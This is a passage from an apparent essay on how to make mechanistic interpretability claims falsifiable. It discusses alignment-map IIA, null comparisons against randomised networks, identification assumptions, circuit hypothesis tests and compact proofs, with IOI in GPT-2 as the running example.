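With linear maps, a researcher would correctly reject the wrong algorithm. With non-linear maps, the same researcher would accept both.

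### A map that exists but that training does not find

On hierarchical equality, the algorithm that stores a copy of the first object had an IIA of about 50% with every kind of map, even the non-linear ones. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to this network, whose inputs are real numbers, but the researchers wanted to know why their result differed from it so much.

They first checked whether the map could fit its own training data. Its IIA on that data was no higher than 0.55 with 1.28 million examples, but over 0.99 with only 1,000. The map apparently had enough capacity to memorise the small set but not the large one. To find out why, they looked for violations of injectivity, but 1.28 million random inputs all produced different states.

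The distances between states suggest why the table was so hard to learn. In the third layer, the closest states with different values for the two equalities were roughly 45 times as far apart as the closest states with the same values, compared with about 2 times among the raw inputs. The network had evidently kept the equalities and almost erased the identity of the objects. So the low IIA reflects something about the network, and an explanation can fail the test when the map's size is limited. But the result depends on that size, and nobody knows what size is right.

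The result also depends on how long the map is trained. For the untrained 31M model, the loss stayed flat between about steps 4,000 and 6,000, then dropped suddenly. A researcher who had stopped at step 5,000 would have reported that the algorithm did not fit.

### Three limits on the alignment map

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. The claim can then fail, as the results for the wrong algorithms show, but the test assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix. A linear map can still isolate the plane that contains the circle, but other encodings may be harder to isolate. If a linear map fails and the researcher replies that the encoding must be non-linear, the claim is as unfalsifiable as before.

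Linear maps can also produce false matches by creating parasite features. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the IIA of these maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves.

A second remedy is to require that the map work on unseen inputs. In the main IOI experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When the researchers used different names for testing, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained 410M model. The trained model still had perfect IIA with non-linear maps and fairly high IIA with linear maps. The untrained model's result makes sense if its map was a kind of lookup table, which would have no entries for new names.

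However, this remedy requires the researcher to know which differences between training and test inputs matter. New samples of the same kind are not enough. The equality tasks used random vectors, so almost every test input was new, yet the untrained MLPs still had an IIA of over 80% and the wrong algorithms still passed. The experiment with new names distinguished a trained model from an untrained one, but did not test whether new names would expose a wrong algorithm in a trained model.

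The third remedy is to penalize the map's complexity. An untrained model needs a large map to match the IOI algorithm and a trained one needs only a small map, so a penalty for size would favour the trained model. However, it is hard to decide how large the penalty should be. Suppose one algorithm has an IIA of 0.90 with a one-layer map, and a rival has an IIA of 1.00 with a four-layer map. If the penalty is 0.02 per layer, the rival scores higher, by 0.92 to 0.88. If it is 0.05 per layer, the rival scores lower, by 0.80 to 0.85. Researchers studying probes faced the same trade-off and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never resolved it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that different measures of simplicity, such as the number of entities in an explanation and the length of its description, can rank explanations differently.

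Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case how to limit the map, and using linear maps where there is reason to expect a linear encoding. The limit makes the claim falsifiable only if researchers keep to it when the test fails. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much of the score comes from the map.

### Narrowing the task after a failure

A claim can become unfalsifiable without any theorem or alignment map if its defenders narrow its scope whenever it fails. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the same model with different data, and a "refusal" feature found in chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text. A defender could reply that the feature was only ever about refusal in chats. That may be true, but if the feature then failed on chats in another language, the defender could narrow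 the claim again. Eventually the claim would cover only the inputs on which it had already succeeded.

Some narrowing is legitimate, since every explanation holds on a limited set of inputs. A useful test is whether the revised claim predicts anything new. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued that good explanations are hard to vary. They define an explanation $E$ as hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

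$$hv(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the observed data given the explanation, and $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. An exception that accommodates one awkward result adds to $k$, so it has to improve the fit enough to pay for itself. They also expect a patch of this kind to do worse on later data, in proportion to its complexity. They suspect that explanations from sparse autoencoders are often too easy to vary, because researchers can enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without much justification.

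After the IOI circuit failed on prompts with two or three occurrences of "Mary", a defender could have limited the claim to prompts with one. Nainani and colleagues instead found that the circuit needed 10 more connections for each additional "Mary". This revision is better because it is easier to falsify. It suggests that a search should find another 10 connections when "Mary" occurs a fourth time.

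### Explaining a null result by compensation

When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Taken alone, this result counts against the claim that those heads produce the answer. The researchers attributed the small drop to backup heads that take over when the name movers are disabled.

A researcher can defend any claim that a component matters by counting a changed output after ablation as evidence and attributing an unchanged output to compensation. Compensation is an acceptable explanation in this case because Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads, which others could then test. Someone who appeals to compensation should be able to find the changes elsewhere that make up for the missing effect, and to show that blocking those changes makes the logit fall by the component's full contribution. If they can do neither, the original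 claim is doubtful.

Rushing and Nanda found that models usually compensate only partly for an ablation. Self-repair is therefore a weak defense of a claim when the ablation has almost no effect, as with the supposed carry in Llama's addition.

The same reasoning applies to other auxiliary assumptions. Sutter and colleagues twice attributed a failed alignment to the map. For the algorithm that copies the first object, they checked this explanation by examining the training data and the network's states. In the other case, a version of Pythia-410M from a different training run had learned IOI, but they could not align it with the algorithm even using complex maps. They suspected that they had trained the map poorly, and said they lacked the computing power to tune it properly. Their suspicion is plausible, but with unrestricted maps, every failure could be explained this way, and no failure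 could count against the algorithm.

### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

A claim also can't be refuted if researchers choose the measure of success after seeing the results. In the dispute over the 2023 interpretability illusion, the patch in GPT-2's MLP block had a large effect on the average logit difference but flipped few predictions, so whether it succeeded depended on the measure. Both measures are reasonable, but a claim that either one can confirm is much harder to refute than a claim tied to one of them.

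The more versions of a test researchers can choose from, the more likely it is that a false explanation will pass at least one. Suppose ten independent versions each have a 5% chance of passing a false explanation. The chance that at least one passes it is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Versions of a faithfulness test are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but Miller and colleagues listed six separate choices that researchers make in such tests. Stopping a test once the results look convincing also adds to the risk, and Asiaee's confidence sequences address this problem.

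Even a measure chosen in advance may be irrelevant to the claim. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) describes "validation metric substitution", in which researchers cite a good faithfulness score or IIA as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the score to the claim.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70m, argues for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis. A claim that misses its threshold has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one. The study credits this practice with three of its most useful results, including the finding that estimates from attribution patching, a fast approximation to patching, were negatively correlated with the measured effects near the end of training. The study did not use pictures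 of what features respond to as a criterion, because no picture could show that a claim was false.

Thresholds must also be high enough that a false claim would fail them. Every component in the IOI circuit passed Wang and colleagues' 1% threshold for minimality, but a component with a trivial role in the task might have passed too.

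## Stating assumptions and refutation conditions before the test

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by writing down, before a test, what it assumes and which result would refute the claim. The assumptions that matter most here are identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a result to support a causal claim. A claim $H$ and its auxiliary assumptions predict a result $O$. To argue in the other direction, from the result to the claim, a researcher needs further conditions $B_1$ to $B_m$ that rule out other ways of getting $O$:

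$$(O \land B_1 \land \dots \land B_m) \Rightarrow H.$$

For example, suppose that patching one head changes the model's answer. This result supports the claim that the head normally carries the relevant information only if the patch did not activate a hidden pathway.

### Assumptions behind the common methods

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the main assumptions for each method. The last column gives ways they can fail.

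| Method | What must be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch activates no parallel pathway, the chosen components account for every pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour | Hidden pathways, backup heads |
| Alignment search | The match between network and algorithm holds under intervention, and the search found it rather than created it | Parasite features, perfect matches in untrained models |
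| Ablation | The information is concentrated in the ablated part, and the ablation removes all of it | Copies elsewhere in the network |
| Sparse autoencoders | The features are the model's own units and cannot be split further | Different features from autoencoders of different sizes |

Ablation also assumes that the replacement value does no damage of its own, but zeros often do. Some evidence supports the last row of the table. Leask and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one.

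Lin and Liu chose ten papers, most of them well known, and a single coder checked whether each stated such assumptions. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some such assumptions. Five treated a good score as support for a causal claim without explaining the connection, three did so with caveats, and two distinguished the score from the claim. Those two, including Makelov and colleagues' work on the subspace illusion, were about how such scores can mislead.

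In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers. They again found no dedicated section, and counted either 19 or 26 papers that relied on a score in this way, depending on how disagreements were settled. But they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract would rarely reveal a section in the main text, so finding none in 30 papers is almost no evidence that such sections are missing. The coders also agreed poorly about how much each paper disclosed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). I would give more weight to the ten-paper audit because it searched the main texts, although Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and do not present it as an estimate for the whole field.

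Their argument doesn't depend on the counts. Correctly measuring what changed after an intervention validates a score, but identifying a cause also requires showing why that change supports one mechanism over the alternatives. For example, Sutter and colleagues correctly measured an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% in untrained language models, but those models did not implement the algorithm.

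Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and how they identify the cause. The main text should then list the assumptions and say, for each one, how it was tested or what would count against it, and how the conclusions change if it fails. For the IOI circuit, one assumption is that the circuit accounts for every pathway the model uses. Lin and Liu criticise Wang and colleagues for not stating this, but Wang and colleagues' completeness search tested something close to it, and the circuit did badly. A numbered list would have made it obvious that a core assumption had failed a test in the same paper.

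### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The evidence a claim needs depends on the kind of claim. Joshi and colleagues use three levels from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation. In their example of a chatbot's refusals, $h$ is the representation at some layer and $y$ is whether the model refuses. The notation $do(h := \tilde{h})$ means a researcher sets $h$ to $\tilde{h}$.

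| Level | Question | Quantity | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does $h$ predict refusal? | $p(y \mid h)$ | A probe |
| Intervention | Does changing $h$ change how often the model refuses? | $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ | Ablation or patching over many prompts |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt $x_0$, where the model complied, would a different $h$ have made it refuse? | $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0)$ | Rerunning the same prompt with $h$ changed |

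Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one, but Joshi and colleagues find that papers often use it that way. A sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations well gives evidence of association, and so does a written description that predicts when a feature will be active. Neither shows that the feature is the concept in the description. Ablating a circuit gives evidence about the effect of that intervention on the tested prompts, but papers often go on to call the circuit the cause of the behaviour.

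Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a particular activation, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without changing that activation and see exactly what would have happened. Claims about concepts are harder to verify. To find out what a model would have done if it had recognised a request as harmful, the researcher has to know which change in activations amounts to recognising harm, and that again requires identification assumptions.

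### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Researchers have found plausible explanations of networks with random weights using probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction. The proposed remedy is to run the whole method on $B$ randomised versions of the network and compare the scores:

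$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B+1}.$$

$T$ is the score on the real network, $T_b$ is the score on randomised network $b$, and the numerator counts the randomised networks that do at least as well as the real one. With 20 randomised networks, $\hat{p}$ is 1/21 (about 0.048) if none does at least as well, and 2/21 (about 0.095) if one does.

The paper applied this to probes, with 100 randomised models for each task. In BERT, probes at every layer predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but at no layer were the results statistically distinguishable from those of the randomised models. For parts of speech, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable. In Pythia-160m, a probe for the locations of places accounted for about 45% of the variation at the embedding layer, before any attention or MLP block had run. Probes on the trained model's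 last layers did clearly better than probes on random layers on top of the same embeddings.

BERT may still have information about sentiment despite these results, because much of that information is in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison with random layers isolates what the trained layers add, whereas a comparison with guessing also counts information they merely pass along.

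Other null comparisons shuffle the labels, randomise a single block, or use a partly trained version of the model. The right comparison depends on the claim. A network with random weights is a good check on whether an alignment map does the task itself, but it doesn't help to choose between two algorithms that both match a trained network. The paper accepts that beating a random network is a low bar. It also proves that adding kinds of intervention to a test can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly or leave it unchanged, so a researcher can't make an explanation unique by testing it less widely.

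### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. Two were in models compiled with Tracr, where the right circuit is known, and researchers had found the other four in trained transformers. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the prompts, within 10 percentage points.
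- **Independence.** Once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality.** Removing a connection from the circuit should usually matter more than removing one that researchers added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
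| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence failures are less serious than they look, because the test counts only whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each prompt. A circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model would fail, while one that scored 2 too high on half of the prompts and 2 too low on the rest would pass. Passing also means only that the data did not rule out that the circuit meets the ideal, and a circuit is more likely to pass when fewer prompts are tested. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often a flawed circuit would pass the equivalence and independence tests.

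The minimality failures are more informative. About 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and half of the Greater-Than circuit's could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. Even a circuit that passes the minimality test may be larger than necessary, because the test removes one connection at a time. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the example of a network that always outputs its second input, $x_2$. A circuit that takes the XOR of three components, carrying $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, also outputs $x_2$ because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves a smaller circuit that works.

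Shi and colleagues also found that the IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so it is far from an arbitrary selection. Removing it also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. But when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, so the damage from removing a circuit is a poor measure of its quality.

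### A null comparison for one variable

A random direction differs from a proposed one in many respects, so beating it may not show much. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, recommends a null comparison that differs from the real intervention only in lacking the variable's identity, as far as possible. The evidence for the claim is the excess over that comparison:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0),$$

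where $\Delta$ is the measured effect, $I_C$ is the intervention on the variable, and $I_0$ is the matched one without it.

The study tested whether a model reuses what caused its answer when it explains that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The explanations rarely mentioned the expert, but the cue could still have influenced the computation that produced them.

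One experiment copied internal states from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, which moved the measured output by 0.194. Copying states from a prompt whose cue named a different option moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option the cue named.

The main experiment looked for a direction that represents which option the cue named. Eftekharizadeh fixed the layer, the measures and the thresholds before reading the test data, and read those data once. To pass, a direction had to satisfy three conditions:

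- Its effect must be statistically distinguishable from zero.
- The null direction must reproduce less than half of that effect, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.
- The null direction's own effect must stay within 0.10 of zero, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the direction accounted for about 95% of the relevant variation between cues, and erasing it had a clear effect, larger than that of erasing a random direction with matching statistics. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the cue labels and fitted a new direction in the same way, erasing that one reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, which the comparison with a random direction would not have revealed.

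The effect was also only 0.0028 on the same scale. This made the third condition nearly useless, because a null direction could have had an effect 35 times as large as the real one and still passed. Every model met that condition in every run.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met all three conditions for one of the two kinds of intervention. Eftekharizadeh also recorded how much each intervention changed the activations. Intervening on the real direction changed them about 3 times as much as intervening on one null direction and about 12 times as much as intervening on the other. The larger change could explain the larger effect, so the pass is weak evidence. A failure is also limited evidence, because under this standard it means only that a causal role is "not established" for the tested site and method. The cue could act through a different route.

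### Axioms for checking each step

Most of these tests compare final outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, also compare the intermediate steps. They divide the network and its explanation into the same number of steps. For each step $i$, a function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's activations into the explanation's terms, and another, $\gamma_i$, translates back. There are four axioms:

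| | Compare the intermediate states | Replace part of the network and compare outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |
| All steps so far | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |

Prefix equivalence, for example, requires that for every $i$

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\alpha_i(N_i(x)) = E_i(x)\big] \geq 1 - \epsilon,$$

where $N_i(x)$ is the network's state after $i$ steps and $E_i(x)$ is what the explanation predicts. Researchers estimate the error rate $\epsilon$ from test inputs, with a confidence bound. Both rows are necessary because errors can add up. Ten steps that are each wrong on 2% of inputs could together be wrong on as many as 20%.

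Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. They concluded that the first layer identifies the clauses, and that 34 neurons in the second check the formula against different combinations of true and false values. The model outputs yes if any of these neurons is active enough. They compared two accounts of what makes each neuron active. In the simple one, a neuron is active if any combination on a list makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, in which some combinations can also make the neuron less active.

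| Account of the neurons | Error rate, predicting which neurons are active | Error rate, predicting the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

A researcher who checked only the answers would prefer the simple lists, although they describe what happens inside the model less accurately. Even the better account is wrong about the neurons for up to 18% of formulas. The axioms don't set an acceptable error rate, so researchers have to decide whether that is good enough.

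Researchers also have some freedom in choosing the translation functions. To reinsert the predicted neuron states, Palumbo and colleagues had to set active neurons to 2, well above their cutoff of 0.5 for calling a neuron active. Without this boost, inserting the decision trees' predictions changed up to 25% of answers. In a second network, which adds numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113, the explanation matched perfectly when they treated two internal states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, the error rate was 100%. Researchers therefore need to fix the definition of "equal" in advance, like any other threshold.

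### Compact proofs

All of these tests sample inputs or interventions. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead used an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy across all possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP block, and used 32-dimensional vectors. The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

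Running a network on all of the roughly 16.8 million inputs proves its accuracy, but this takes a lot of computation and no understanding of how the network works. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof. For the parts of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, the proof assumes the values that would reduce accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, and it avoids having to choose whether to replace those parts' values with zeros, averages or resampled values.

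| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Separate what the head attends to from what it copies | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about 4 million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third guarantees only 70.2% accuracy, though the models are right 99.9% of the time. A loose guarantee can mean that the explanation is wrong or that the proof uses crude estimates, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which. But Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was tighter for models that fitted the explanation better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value the method because it rewards accuracy and simplicity together and works with a causal explanation from any source.

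The main obstacle is that small errors compound. If a proof approximates several matrices separately and assumes their errors combine in the worst way, its estimate of the total error can be orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel in practice.

The method has not yet scaled to large models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended it to an MLP block, aiming for a proof whose required computation grows with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, instead of their product. People still had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs many layers from one shared set of features.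 For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, this gave meaningful guarantees for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model.

Hadad and colleagues prove faithfulness within a small region around a given input. They join a network and a proposed circuit into one larger network, then use verification software to check whether any input in that region makes the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. They can also check a continuous range of patched values this way. On small image classifiers, circuits found by sampling became unfaithful under tiny changes to the input, while the certified circuits stayed faithful throughout the region.

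### A testable claim about indirect object identification

For a language model, a researcher will usually have to rely on sampled tests, but can still state the claim precisely. Take Wang and colleagues' claim that the duplicate token and induction heads tell the S-inhibition heads where the repeated name first occurred, not which name it is. Three prompts can separate these possibilities:

- Base: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
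- Position source: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Name source: "When Mary and Paul went to the store, Paul gave a drink to"

The thresholds below are illustrative, though the results that Wang and colleagues reported on their own prompts would satisfy them.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Domain | GPT-2 small, on two-name IOI prompts in which one name occurs twice |
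| Component | The duplicate token and induction heads, at the second occurrence of the repeated name |
| Intervention | Copy these heads' outputs from the position source, and separately from the name source, into the base run |
| Predicted effect | The position source lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and the name source barely changes it |
| Threshold | Position effect at least 80%, and name effect at most 20%, of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves with the position source |
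| Null comparison | Sources that change only the place and the object, and equally many random heads from the same layers |
| Named rival | The heads pass on the name, so the name source should lower the logit difference and the position source should not |
| Shifted inputs | New templates, some with a neutral sentence between the two clauses |
| Refuting result | On either set of prompts, a 95% confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of a threshold |

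If the claim is right, patching from the position source makes later heads avoid the first name, which is "Mary" in the base prompt, and so pushes the model towards "John". The source's correct answer is also "Mary", so the model can't produce this result by copying it. The name source tests the opposite possibility, that the heads pass on the name itself. If they pass on "Paul", nothing should stop the name movers from attending to "John".

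Suppose patching the S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference by 3.0. Patching from the position source lowers it by 2.6, from the name source by 1.2, and from a source that changes only the place and object by 0.1. After subtracting 0.1 from the position and name effects, they are 83% and 37% of 3.0. If the confidence intervals are narrow, this refutes the claim that the heads pass on only the position, because they appear to pass on the name too. The same results would count as support for a vaguer claim that these heads "help".

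If an interval includes a threshold, the result is inconclusive. If the claim holds on the original templates but fails on the new ones, it is false as stated, because its domain includes both. A narrower claim would need its own prediction and new data.

This test doesn't fit anything to the data, so it doesn't need a comparison with a randomised network. It still relies on the identification assumptions that the patched states don't activate hidden pathways and that the logit difference is a fair measure of the behaviour. The researcher can partly check the first assumption by measuring how far the patched states diverge from natural ones.

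### Cost, thresholds and exploratory work

Many null comparisons take little time or computation, which partly answers the objection that these standards require too much of both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that shuffling labels or randomising one block requires no retraining of the model, and that 20 comparisons are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Comparisons take much longer when each one requires a new search. The alignment map for addition took 95 minutes to train for one layer, so 20 comparisons would take about 32 hours. That seems acceptable for a paper's central claim but not for every layer and every idea.

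Lin and Liu also consider the worry that lists of assumptions will become boilerplate. This is a real risk, because a sentence such as "we assume that the patch activates no other pathway" takes no effort to write. It becomes useful when researchers add what they would expect to see if the assumption were false.

Thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. Nothing about GPT-2 makes 80% a better threshold than 75%, and a claim that reaches 79% is not much worse than one that reaches 81%. An arbitrary threshold is still useful if researchers can't adjust it after the test. They can also publish the effect and its interval so that readers can apply a different threshold.

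The strongest objection to stating assumptions and refutation conditions in advance is that researchers learned much of what they know about circuits by exploring without a hypothesis. The negative name movers play no part in the three-step algorithm for IOI, and a study that only tested that algorithm might have missed them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly excludes exploratory work from its framework because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. Even researchers who take the pragmatic view and care only about usefulness need a null comparison once they claim that a method works.

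A project can include both exploration and testing if they use different data. Eftekharizadeh revised the methods freely on one set of questions, made the remaining choices on another, and kept a third for the test. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the second set, with a confidence interval above zero, but on the test set the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.
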